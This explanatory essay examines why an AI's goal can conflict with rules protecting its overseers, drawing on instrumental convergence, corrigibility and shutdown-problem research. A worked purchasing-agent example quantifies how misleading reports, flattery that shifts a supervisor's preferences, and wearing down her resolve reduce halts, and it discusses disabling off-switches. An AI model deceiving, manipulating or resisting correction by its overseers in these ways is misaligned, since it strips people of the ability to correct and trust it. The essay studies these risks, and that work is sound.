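# Why an AI's own goals push against rules that protect its overseers

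## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Organisations that use an AI system usually give it rules, some of which protect its overseers. An overseer is a person with the power and the job to check, correct, pause or shut down the system, such as a manager who approves its purchases, an engineer who can retrain it, or an operator who can switch it off. An overseer-protecting rule forbids the system to deceive, manipulate, coerce or wear down these people. Developers already write such rules. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and its first priority is that they be "broadly safe", which Anthropic explains as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI".

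According to an argument dating back to 2008, it may be harder to get an AI to keep following rules that protect its overseers than most other rules, because the AI's own goal works against them. A goal here means the outcome that the AI's choices promote, whether a programmer wrote it in, a user asked for it or training instilled it.

### The claim in three steps

1. Overseers can stop an AI system or change it.
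2. If stopping or changing the system would cost its goal something, any change in the overseers that makes them less likely to act helps the goal.
3. A rule against causing such changes therefore stands between the goal and a gain. Most rules do not.

An AI system's overseers can ordinarily approve or refuse the actions it proposes, correct its work, give it new instructions, retrain it, or shut it down temporarily or for good. Retraining can alter the system's goal itself. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) sorts the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own) into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives ten principles for managing the risks of such agents, and lists interruptibility and human oversight separately.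 The separation makes sense, because an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. All of these powers depend on a person's judgement, which gives a system with its own goal a reason to influence that judgement.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) formalizes the step from power to incentive. In the paper, humans hold a "sovereign veto" over an AI's goal, meaning they can modify, cap, suspend or terminate the goal, or the AI itself, at any time and for any reason. The paper's central claim is that the expected attainment of the goal falls strictly as humans become readier to use this veto.

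The claim has two qualifications. First, it compares cases in which everything else about the humans stays the same, including their capacity to intervene, the resources they supply and the damage an intervention would do to the goal. In practice these can change together, and a supervisor too tired to halt an agent may also be too tired to approve its next request. Second, the claim covers only an AI with a settled goal, meaning one that expects no useful correction from its overseers, either to the goal or to its own mistakes. An AI that thinks its supervisor might catch a real error has a reason to keep that supervisor alert and well informed, so the conclusion can fail for it.

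The same reasoning applies to what overseers believe. Arbital's *Programmer deception*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, compares the best outcome an AI can reach if its programmers believe the truth with the best it can reach if they believe something false. If the false belief leads to a better outcome by the standard of the AI's goal, the AI has an incentive to deceive them. The AI doesn't need to be hostile to anyone for this to hold, but it must be able to choose actions for their consequences and understand its programmers well enough to predict how their beliefs will affect what they do.

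An AI can gain from manipulating people even when shutdown is not at stake. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if any step towards a goal involves programmers or users, the AI has by default an incentive to "optimize" those people. He gives the example of an AI that faithfully takes instructions from its users. It will forecast more success when the instructions are easier, so even this obedient system stands to gain by nudging users towards easier requests.

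Breaking many of the rules an AI receives would neither help nor hinder its goal. For nearly any system, a rule to write dates with the day before the month is like this. Other rules do hinder a goal, as a spending cap does for an agent whose job is to buy things. With rules that protect overseers, the conflict depends much less on what the goal is. Whether a system is buying paper or translating novels, breaking these rules can help it reach its goal if its overseers might interrupt it and set that goal back. How many goals this covers is disputed.

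### Goals, expected utility, means and ends

Researchers usually state the argument in terms of decision theory. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number according to how well that outcome serves the goal. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a bet on a fair coin has a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, its expected utility is 5.

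The usual reason for supposing that an AI will act as though it were maximising such a number is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained it plainly in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that an agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser is open to exploitation and can lose resources without gaining anything by its own values. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives round in circles burning fuel. He expected that a system able to examine and rewrite itself would remove such flaws if the repair took few enough resources.

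That claim describes a limit, and real systems may be far from it. The three steps require only a system whose choices reliably favour some outcomes over others, and which can tell that its overseers affect those outcomes. The system may not even need to calculate explicitly. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes how a system can develop a habit of acquiring computing power through training alone. If it happens to acquire more and does better as a result, training can reinforce the behaviour that came before.

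Something is instrumentally useful when it is a means to a goal and not wanted for itself. Arbital illustrates the difference with a bad inference. An observer who sees that every airline passenger has a ticket might conclude that passengers have a drive to buy tickets and would happily buy another, but they bought tickets to get somewhere. Similarly, an AI might mislead its supervisor without any desire to mislead people as such, so a designer who looked for that desire and found none would have learned little about whether the AI would mislead anyone. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, has a similar complaint about "drive", Omohundro's word for tendencies of this sort, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that one would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reason to.

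Instrumental pressure is the gain in expected utility that a kind of action would bring to the goal, whether or not the system chooses the action. An action can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another option. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco on a 20,000-dollar flight, but also on a 400-dollar one. So the claim about overseers, taken strictly, is that breaking the rules that protect them would bring a gain, and that this gain keeps counting in favour of the forbidden action. Whether a system ever acts on it depends on what other options it has and how they compare.

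### From the chess robot to the programmers

The idea was originally about machines protecting themselves, and overseers became part of it later. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess would, without special precautions, resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviours would follow from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", without anyone programming them in. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure.

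*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, uses it against roboticists' reassurance to nervous onlookers that people can always unplug the machine. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument to a single sentence. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

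In his 2008 talk, Omohundro barely mentioned the person who could unplug the robot. He described the robot copying itself, stealing and resisting to avoid being unplugged, but did not discuss what it might gain by changing that person's mind.

Bostrom gave the idea its general form and its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around. Another is what Bostrom called goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to serve its present goal later if it still has that goal, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to the goal.

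Bostrom thought that, for software, preserving its goals was a more fundamental aim than preserving itself, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. An engineer who retrains a system may therefore threaten its goal more seriously than an operator who stops one running instance. Bostrom also observed that an agent might have reason to eliminate humans as threats, but he did not list deceiving or manipulating the people in charge among the convergent means.

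*Corrigibility*, a January 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, appears to contain the earliest full statement of the claim about overseers. It cites a closely related worry from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which described an AI that behaves as its makers wish until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

In the paper's argument, programmers mean to build an agent with one utility function, U*, but mistakenly build one with another, U. If the agent learns of the mistake, it still maximises U, so the knowledge alone doesn't make it defer to what the programmers intended. Switching to U* rates poorly by U, so by default the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch. Because the programmers are the ones who would make the switch, the paper concludes that there could be agents "with incentives to manipulate or deceive their programmers".

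Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an agent without this problem. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems. They added that most possible utility functions would give an agent incentives to manipulate or deceive its programmers.

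They also proved a small result about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. Suppose one of its possible first actions is a manipulation, such as a deception, that loses it some utility but makes a press less likely. The agent will prefer the manipulation if it gets little enough utility from shutting down. Its expected gain is the reduction in the chance of a press multiplied by how much more utility it gets from running on than from shutting down, and it manipulates when that gain exceeds the loss. They presented this as a toy model and had no machine to test it on, since they were writing about systems that did not yet exist.

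The result adds to Omohundro's robot example that an agent may be willing to sacrifice some of its goal to keep its overseers from acting. The paper also suggests that a penalty for deception would mostly lead the agent to look for forms of deception that the penalty missed.

Later writers have mostly extended the list or restated the point. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* warns of a pressure to make programmers believe that an AI is safely aligned "whether or not it is". It also notes that resisting shutdown helps an AI achieve its goal, whether that goal is making paperclips or human flourishing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise observes that seemingly benign goals can lead to deception, manipulation or resistance to shutdown.

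### A purchasing agent with two rules

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies and scores it on the number of orders it places in a quarter. The agent's only goal is to raise that number, so an order for goods the company no longer needs counts as much as any other. The agent places 100 orders if its supervisor lets it run for the whole quarter, but only 40 if the supervisor halts it partway.

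The supervisor decides whether to halt the agent mainly from the agent's own reports. When those reports are honest, the chance of a halt is 50 per cent, so the agent's expected score is half of 100 plus half of 40, or 70. The agent's goal is fixed, and even an excellent reason for halting it would not add an order to the count.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent not to mislead its supervisor and to give purchase orders only even numbers. The company cares a great deal about hearing the truth and hardly at all about the numbering, which an old accounting system once required. The agent understands both rules equally well, and nobody checks closely whether it follows either one. Which rule will it keep following?

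## Which goals conflict with oversight

Requiring even order numbers doesn't conflict with the agent's goal, since a purchase counts the same whatever its number. Requiring honest reports does, but only because the supervisor sometimes halts the agent after reading them, and it then places fewer orders. If halts didn't reduce its orders, the agent would have no more reason to mislead its supervisor than to use odd numbers. Anyone judging whether an agent will have reason to break a rule therefore has to start with its goal and ask how the overseers' interventions would hinder it.

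### What an intervention costs a goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark writes the expected loss from possible intervention as d = vL, where v is the chance that overseers intervene and L is the expected loss to the goal if they do. An agent that would expect a score of X* if nobody ever intervened expects X* − d when somebody might. The purchasing agent would expect 100 orders without intervention, but it has a 0.5 chance of being halted, which would leave it with 40. So L is 60, d is 30, and the agent expects 70 orders.

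The discount also limits what the agent can gain by making halts rarer. If the supervisor halted it in only one quarter out of a hundred, d would be 0.6 orders, so a scheme to reduce it would not be worth losing even one order. Clark acknowledges that his argument gives the sign of the incentive but not its size. For a well-behaved agent, which gives its overseers little cause to step in, he writes that the incentive "exists in sign and vanishes in force". Hardware failures and rival systems also discount any goal that takes time, and the overseers' share of the total discount may be small.

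The discount is zero for some goals. An agent whose job is to send one email loses nothing if it is halted after sending it. Clark leaves out such goals, along with goals that an agent can finish by handing over the work or by starting a process that continues without it. He also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to the kind of AI that Eric Drexler thinks may arrive, which would supply bounded services one job at a time and carry no goal from one job to the next. A modest target has the same effect. If the purchasing agent needed only 40 orders and didn't care about the rest, it would still have everything it wanted after a halt.

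More frequent intervention does not always set a goal back more. Suppose one supervisor halts the agent with a chance of 0.4, and each halt loses 60 orders. Her successor intervenes with a chance of 0.8 but only pauses the agent, and each pause loses 20 orders. The discount, or expected loss, falls from 24 orders to 16, so the agent does better under the more active supervisor. This is why Clark holds the severity of interventions fixed when he claims that overseers who are more ready to intervene mean a larger discount.

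The most important condition for a goal to conflict with oversight is that it is settled. An agent can be quite certain of what it wants without its goal being settled, because it may still expect its overseers to catch its mistakes.

Suppose the purchasing agent knows that it sometimes misreads contracts, and that an uncorrected misreading leaves it with 10 orders, where a halt would leave it with 40. If three halts in four catch such an error, the average halt gains it 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 orders and loses it 0.25 × 60 = 15. L is now −7.5 and d is −3.75, so the agent expects more orders with a supervisor than without one. It would break even if two halts in three were correct. Below that share, oversight reduces the orders it expects, even though many of the halts help it. Above that share, the agent has reason to leave the supervisor alone only because it doubts its own judgement. If it could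 tell which halts were mistaken, it would gain by preventing just those.

Clark's paper is a preprint that he revised with the help of language models, and it has not been peer reviewed. That matters little here, because he describes the claim, with its conditions attached, as nearly analytic, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. The hard part is deciding whether a real goal meets the conditions.

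Goals that sound kind can conflict with oversight. A goal that truly requires people to live well gives an AI no reason to remove them, though Clark points out that careless wording can lose this protection, because a world without people perfectly satisfies the goal of minimising human suffering. But the people who can halt a system are a small group of operators, laboratory staff and regulators, and they act on liability, caution, competition and political pressure as well as the public's welfare. If they halt a system that is doing people good, they set back its goal. A benevolent AI that expects this has a reason to make its overseers less ready to halt it, unless its goal also values people's informed control over it for its own sake.

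### An agent that is unsure what it should want

The best-known example of an agent that gains from oversight comes from the off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. In the game, a robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

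Suppose a robot's plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who never errs, only good plans go ahead, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong call at a rate e, some good plans are blocked and some bad ones are approved, so the expected value is 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Deferring is therefore better than acting alone if the human errs less than 40% of the time.

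The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If p is the robot's probability that the plan is good and e is the human's error rate, acting alone is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better than acting alone when p is below 1 − e, meaning the robot's confidence in its plan is lower than the human's reliability. Deferring is better than switching off when p is above e. The values below are for a human who errs one time in ten.

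| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its plan is good can only lose by letting a human veto it. In its own view, it has made no errors for the human to catch, so the veto would change the outcome only when the human mistakenly blocks a good plan.

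The robot must also have accurate beliefs about the human. Clark cites Ryan Carey's finding that an agent with mistaken assumptions about the human's rationality or values can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. If the robot in the example wrongly believes that its human errs half the time, it calculates that deferring is worth 1 and acts alone, even though deferring is really worth 5. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the human wants and acts on it can do better than one that follows orders.

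The more serious objection is that the robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns about the human, because learning tends to move its confidence down the table. According to Clark, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn, and only then decide. Suppose the robot could find out for certain whether the plan is good. If it disabled the switch, it would run the plan only when the plan was good and expect 6. If the switch still worked, the human would block a tenth of the good plans by mistake, and the robot would expect 5.4. Both figures are higher than the 5 it expects from deferring without knowing whether the plan is good, but the working switch now lowers its expected payoff by 0.6.

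One can reply that an agent in a changing world keeps meeting new plans it is unsure about. That seems right, but it means deference lasts only while overseers know something the agent cannot learn more easily elsewhere. Clark calls the expected value of being corrected "a wasting asset", because it falls as the agent grows more competent. He adds that the game covers shutdown better than it covers a change of goal. The robot learns something about what the human wants when the human switches it off, but if someone rewrites it to want something else altogether, it no longer pursues its old aim of serving that human.

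Whether present AI systems have settled goals is an open question. Clark conjectures that they usually do, because an agent doubts its goal only if its designers make the goal an unknown for it to estimate, which current training methods do not do. He acknowledges rivals to this conjecture, including Paul Christiano's view that correctable agents tend to stay correctable because they help fix their own remaining faults. Clark also concedes that people catch a model's errors when they train it on human feedback, so a system could well come out of training expecting correction to be useful.

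### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom's convergence thesis covers a very wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the conclusion, carefully explains what they proved.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to these three end states in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. With nine rooms, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the possible orders.

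Turner and colleagues define "most goals" by taking any assignment of rewards to states, shuffling it in every possible way, and counting which choices come out best. If one choice opens up a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so it tends to be the best choice under fewer shuffles. Turner and colleagues likewise define power as an agent's average ability to collect reward across the many goals it might have.

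The theorem describes an agent that maximises its reward perfectly, and it counts possible goals without modelling how an agent acquires one. Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and Clark takes this as a caution against applying results like this one to them.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered every goal that an agent might have learned in training, given that it behaved perfectly in every situation it met there. Training doesn't constrain the rewards that the agent attaches to situations it never met. So for any such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, another goal fits the training equally well but swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. A patient enough agent with this second goal will stay on. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, and the new situation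 offers many such states, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that acts on a universe divided into regions. Extra resources can only expand what the agent can do, so it has reason to take them even from regions it doesn't care about. It cooperates and trades only as long as that gets it more than taking what it wants by other means. The model concerns resources, and overseers appear in the paper only in passing, as people whom a system with a mistaken goal could have incentives to deceive.

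### Thornley's button

The formal work closest to the claim about overseers is Elliott Thornley's (2024), because his agent chooses whether to influence somebody else's decision. Someone may press a button that shuts the agent down, and the agent can make a press less likely, make it more likely, or leave the button alone.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the six assumptions behind Thornley's result. Five are familiar from decision theory, though philosophers have disputed several of them. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better prospects, does not mind when probability moves between prospects it ranks equally, and plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. The sixth assumption is that the agent ranks two histories equally if they differ only in whether or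 how it interfered with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably act to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two. Thornley also showed, under mild further conditions, that agents will often give up something to interfere with the button, and that more patient agents will give up more.

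The result is conditional, so it does not establish how many agents prefer to stay on. The purchasing agent does, since it places 100 orders if the supervisor lets it run and 40 if she does not. For an agent like this, the theorem depends heavily on the sixth assumption. If training had given the agent a strong dislike of manipulating its supervisor, it would no longer rank two quarters equally just because they ended with the same number of orders, and the theorem would not apply. Thornley defends the assumption by arguing that it would be difficult to train agents by hand to dislike interfering with their shutdown buttons. If he is wrong, rules that protect overseers have a better chance of working than his theorem suggests.

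Thorstad also objects that Thornley's agent faces a shutdown button but no one asks it to stop, and a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but when told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent that is asked to stop may take the request as a sign that carrying on will turn out badly, and if the human sounds alarmed enough, it may come to want the shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also not think it equally good to obey a request and to obstruct one. Thorstad argues that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that future agents will be badly confused about human wishes, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state those wishes emphatically.

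His point about belief repeats the argument of the off-switch game and has the same limit. A request to stop is useful evidence only to an agent whose goal depends on whatever prompted the request. The purchasing agent learns that its supervisor is unhappy, but that gives it no reason to think it will place fewer orders if it continues. His point about preference is stronger, because developers do try to train AI systems to respect people's wishes. But neither man's argument can establish how strong or how general that respect is in a given system.

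The two also differ in scope. Thorstad asks whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he expressly leaves aside the broader requirement that an agent not manipulate or deceive its programmers. His question doesn't cover everyday cases, such as a supervisor halting a purchasing agent because the storeroom is full. In such cases, he expects little dispute that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, as experiments on language models have found.

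### Whether counting predicts anything

Thorstad objects to the counting theorems because an agent's goals are not chosen at random. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make it any more likely. He makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar. An agent that has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if it never met one in training, because trained systems learn general features of situations, such as theft.

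His neatest argument replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem's way of counting implies that most goals favour going there over staying in the world. If that count is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would notice that all those states are much the same, the number of states was never a good guide, and shutdown should not have counted as less favoured merely because it is a single state.

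This looks like a sound case against using the theorems to forecast behaviour. A defender can still make the weaker claim that developers cannot rule out a conflicting goal merely by intending a good one. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to value the keys, and then collected keys and ignored the chests. He answers that such failures come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. That counts against the old picture of a machine that follows its instructions too literally, but a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months of work towards a target.

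Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and finds that this implies less than people had supposed. He argues that random desires would bias an agent's choices without guaranteeing any of them. He finds a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't consider an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote it. He also doubts that a preference for keeping options open would turn an agent against humanity, since getting rid of people would leave it fewer others to interact with.

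Clark replies that the two biases Gallow does not reject are the ones that matter for oversight. Overseers can change an agent's desires by retraining it and cut off its later choices by halting it. Clark does not need a general bias towards survival, because his argument starts from a particular goal. If that goal takes a year to achieve and someone switches the agent off partway through, the agent is less likely to achieve it, whatever other agents tend to want.

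In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the convergence thesis is true. He models an agent choosing between branches of a decision tree. Each branch leaves the agent able to bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. He assumes that we know only that the agent values something, not what it values. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take the branch with the larger set.

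Survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and an agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney admits that this takes some idealising. It assumes that an agent gives up nothing by surviving, whereas in most real choices each option closes off something that another would have left open. That may explain much of why he and Gallow differ.

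Tarsney proves that when options involve such trade-offs, no general ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two branches. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes good and one bad prefers the first branch, where it can guarantee a good outcome, because the second gives it at most a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second branch, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

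Tarsney does not apply this to overseers, but it fits them closely. Overseers who catch disasters do something like removing the worst outcome, and escaping them is something like boosting the best one. An agent that would be satisfied with nearly any result, and would find only a few terrible, may want to keep its overseers, while an agent with one difficult goal has more reason to get rid of them. So to tell whether an agent will come into conflict with oversight, one has to know something about the shape of its goal, such as how many outcomes would satisfy it.

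Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility. If AI systems face many powerful rivals, as people do now, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting their conduct. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he mostly does not say how much more likely an agent is to choose more power over less. He thinks exact figures are in a sense unimportant, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be reason enough to worry.

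Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an act to promote a goal, and argues that the accounts philosophers have offered do not support the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence. His argument is a problem for a thesis about every possible goal, but less of a problem for a claim about a purchasing agent that is trying to increase a number its supervisor's halts reduce.

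### What helps a goal and what an agent will do

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of convergence conflates the claim that certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An artificial agent may also have several goals, some of which may limit how it pursues the others. He adds that predicting human extinction or permanent disempowerment requires the far stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

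The distinction between gaining from something and pursuing it is a good one, and it is compatible with the idea of instrumental pressure, which refers only to the gain. Thorstad would still find the money in the bank useful, but his scruples outweigh the gain. Some people's scruples are weaker, which is why banks have locks. Judging whether someone is safe to leave alone with the vault therefore requires knowing about their scruples as well as their finances.

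Tarsney considers agents with a built-in aversion to seeking power. If nobody knows anything about an agent's basic preferences, he suggests, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents would still tend to seek power on balance. But developers do know something about their systems' preferences, because they train them deliberately, and a rule against manipulating overseers is an attempt to instil one of these aversions. Whether the aversion is strong enough to outweigh the gain from power differs from system to system, so it can't be determined from a theorem about unknown agents.

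### The narrower claim

Most of this dispute is about the claim that most goals conflict with oversight. Whether it is true depends on how one counts goals, which goals training produces, and how often agents expect useful correction. The critics have shown that nobody has established the claim in general.

The overseer argument depends on a narrower claim, that when a goal conflicts with oversight, changes that make its overseers less likely to intervene usually serve that goal. This follows almost directly from d = vL. If an intervention would set a goal back, then making the intervention less likely, while the setback stays the same size, serves the goal. This reasoning requires no assumption about how goals are distributed, so Gallow's biases and Thorstad's doubts about random goals do not affect it. Thornley's theorem has the same conditional form.

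An AI's goal usually gives it a reason to change its supervisor, but there are exceptions that depend on the case. The change may set the goal back in another way, as when a supervisor grows too tired to approve requests. The agent may have no way to change the supervisor without giving up too much, in which case, according to Clark, it may regret missing the benefit but has no plan to pursue. Or the agent's goal may include the supervisor's informed control, so that manipulating her would defeat part of that goal.

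The same model's goals can also conflict with oversight in one job and not in another. A system that translates one page per request, and aims only to translate that page well, loses nothing if someone switches it off between pages. If the same system runs a publisher's whole list for a year, with the number of finished books as its goal, a shutdown in the spring would stop it from finishing the rest. It would then benefit if the publisher were slow to switch it off, even though nobody had retrained it.

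The purchasing agent loses 60 orders each time it is halted, so every ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of a halt gains it six orders on average, whatever change in the supervisor causes the drop.

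## How false beliefs, changed preferences and weakened resolve serve a goal

Before the supervisor halts the purchasing agent, she has to use evidence, chiefly the agent's own reports, to form a belief about what it is doing. She might conclude, for example, that it is ordering goods nobody needs. She then judges, by her own preferences, whether this is bad enough to justify a halt. Finally, she needs resolve, which is the readiness to act on that judgement even though a halt may mean an awkward meeting and a week of placing orders by hand.

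*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of what a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to affect the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Knowledge covers evidence and belief, intentions cover preferences, and self-control covers resolve. Power depends more on the equipment than on the person. An agent could also escape a halt by disabling the stop button, which a rule against deceiving people or wearing them down would not cover. Because oversight needs all four conditions, an agent can undermine it by removing any one of them.

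Suppose the agent reported honestly for 100 quarters. In 75 of them, the supervisor would come to believe that it was over-ordering. In 60 of those 75, she would judge that she ought to halt it, and in 50 of those 60 she would do so. Making her less likely to take any one of these steps reduces the number of halts, even if she is as likely as before to take the others.

| What the agent does | She believes it is over-ordering | She judges that she should halt it | She halts it | Expected orders |
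|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 75 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Gives her a false belief | 15 | 12 | 10 | 94 |
| Changes her preferences | 75 | 24 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakens her resolve | 75 | 60 | 30 | 82 |

The ranking would differ for another supervisor, such as one who checks every invoice and is hard to deceive but may be easy to tire. Combining two methods also gains less than the sum of their separate gains. Once a false belief has cut the halts to 10 in 100, weakening her resolve as well cuts them to 6, which adds only 2.4 orders, compared with 12 when her resolve is weakened alone.

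### False beliefs

The agent gains 24 orders by sending a misleading report. The supervisor is willing to leave a useful agent running, so the report only has to make the agent look useful. The agent could claim that the storeroom is half empty, or describe the quarter's urgent purchases and leave out the rest.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects. A sender gives a signal, and the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own. The receiver then acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender or could do so. The definition leaves out intention, so nobody has to settle whether a machine can mean to mislead. Honest mistakes don't count, because an agent that misreads the stock records and passes on the error holds the same belief as its supervisor. In the example, the supervisor's judgement is as good as ever,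 since she still decides on a halt in four out of five quarters in which she believes there is waste, but she now believes it far less often.

To deceive its overseer, the agent must know which evidence reaches her and what she would conclude from it. It needs to know little about her values except that she dislikes waste. Knowing what she doesn't check helps most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect can choose its plans, explanations and timing to keep problems out of sight. Arbital's list of pressures that work against correction includes a pressure to model humans in as much detail as possible. The example shows one reason for this pressure, which is that the agent has less to falsify when it knows her habits better.

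A false belief lasts until better evidence arrives. If a storeroom is full, invoices keep coming in as evidence, and eventually somebody opens the door. To maintain the false belief, the agent has to keep its later reports consistent with its earlier ones. Chen and colleagues use the term "sustained deception" for cases where a receiver's beliefs differ from the truth over many steps in a way that benefits the sender.

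The supervisor might also discover the lie. Suppose the agent is then always halted and ends up with 40 orders, but expects 94 if the lie goes undiscovered. If the chance of discovery is q, an agent that lies expects 94 − 54q orders, which is more than the 70 it expects from honesty when q is below about 44%.

The overseer would notice a mismatch between the agent's reports and some other record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries of its work against the raw log of its actions, which helps only if the agent cannot edit the log.

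### Changed preferences

Now suppose that the agent reports the full storeroom accurately but tries to make the supervisor mind the waste less. For months it praises firms that buy early, calls worries about stock timid, and thanks her warmly whenever she lets a large order through. She still learns of the waste in 75 quarters out of 100, but she thinks it justifies a halt in only 24 of them, and the agent gains 18 orders. She has the facts right but cares less about them, whereas an invented shortage would have given her a false belief.

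The agent needs to know more about her as a person than it did for the misleading report, such as what she is proud of and whose good opinion she wants. Alternatively, it could try many approaches over time and repeat whatever preceded her approvals, without understanding her character.

The effect may last longer than that of a false belief, because an invoice can't disprove a preference. Once she minds waste less, she also has less reason to want her old attitude back. She is also unlikely to notice the change, since she would judge it by her new standards. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude in which people's beliefs, values or actions came to fit reality less well. Those people rated the conversations favourably.

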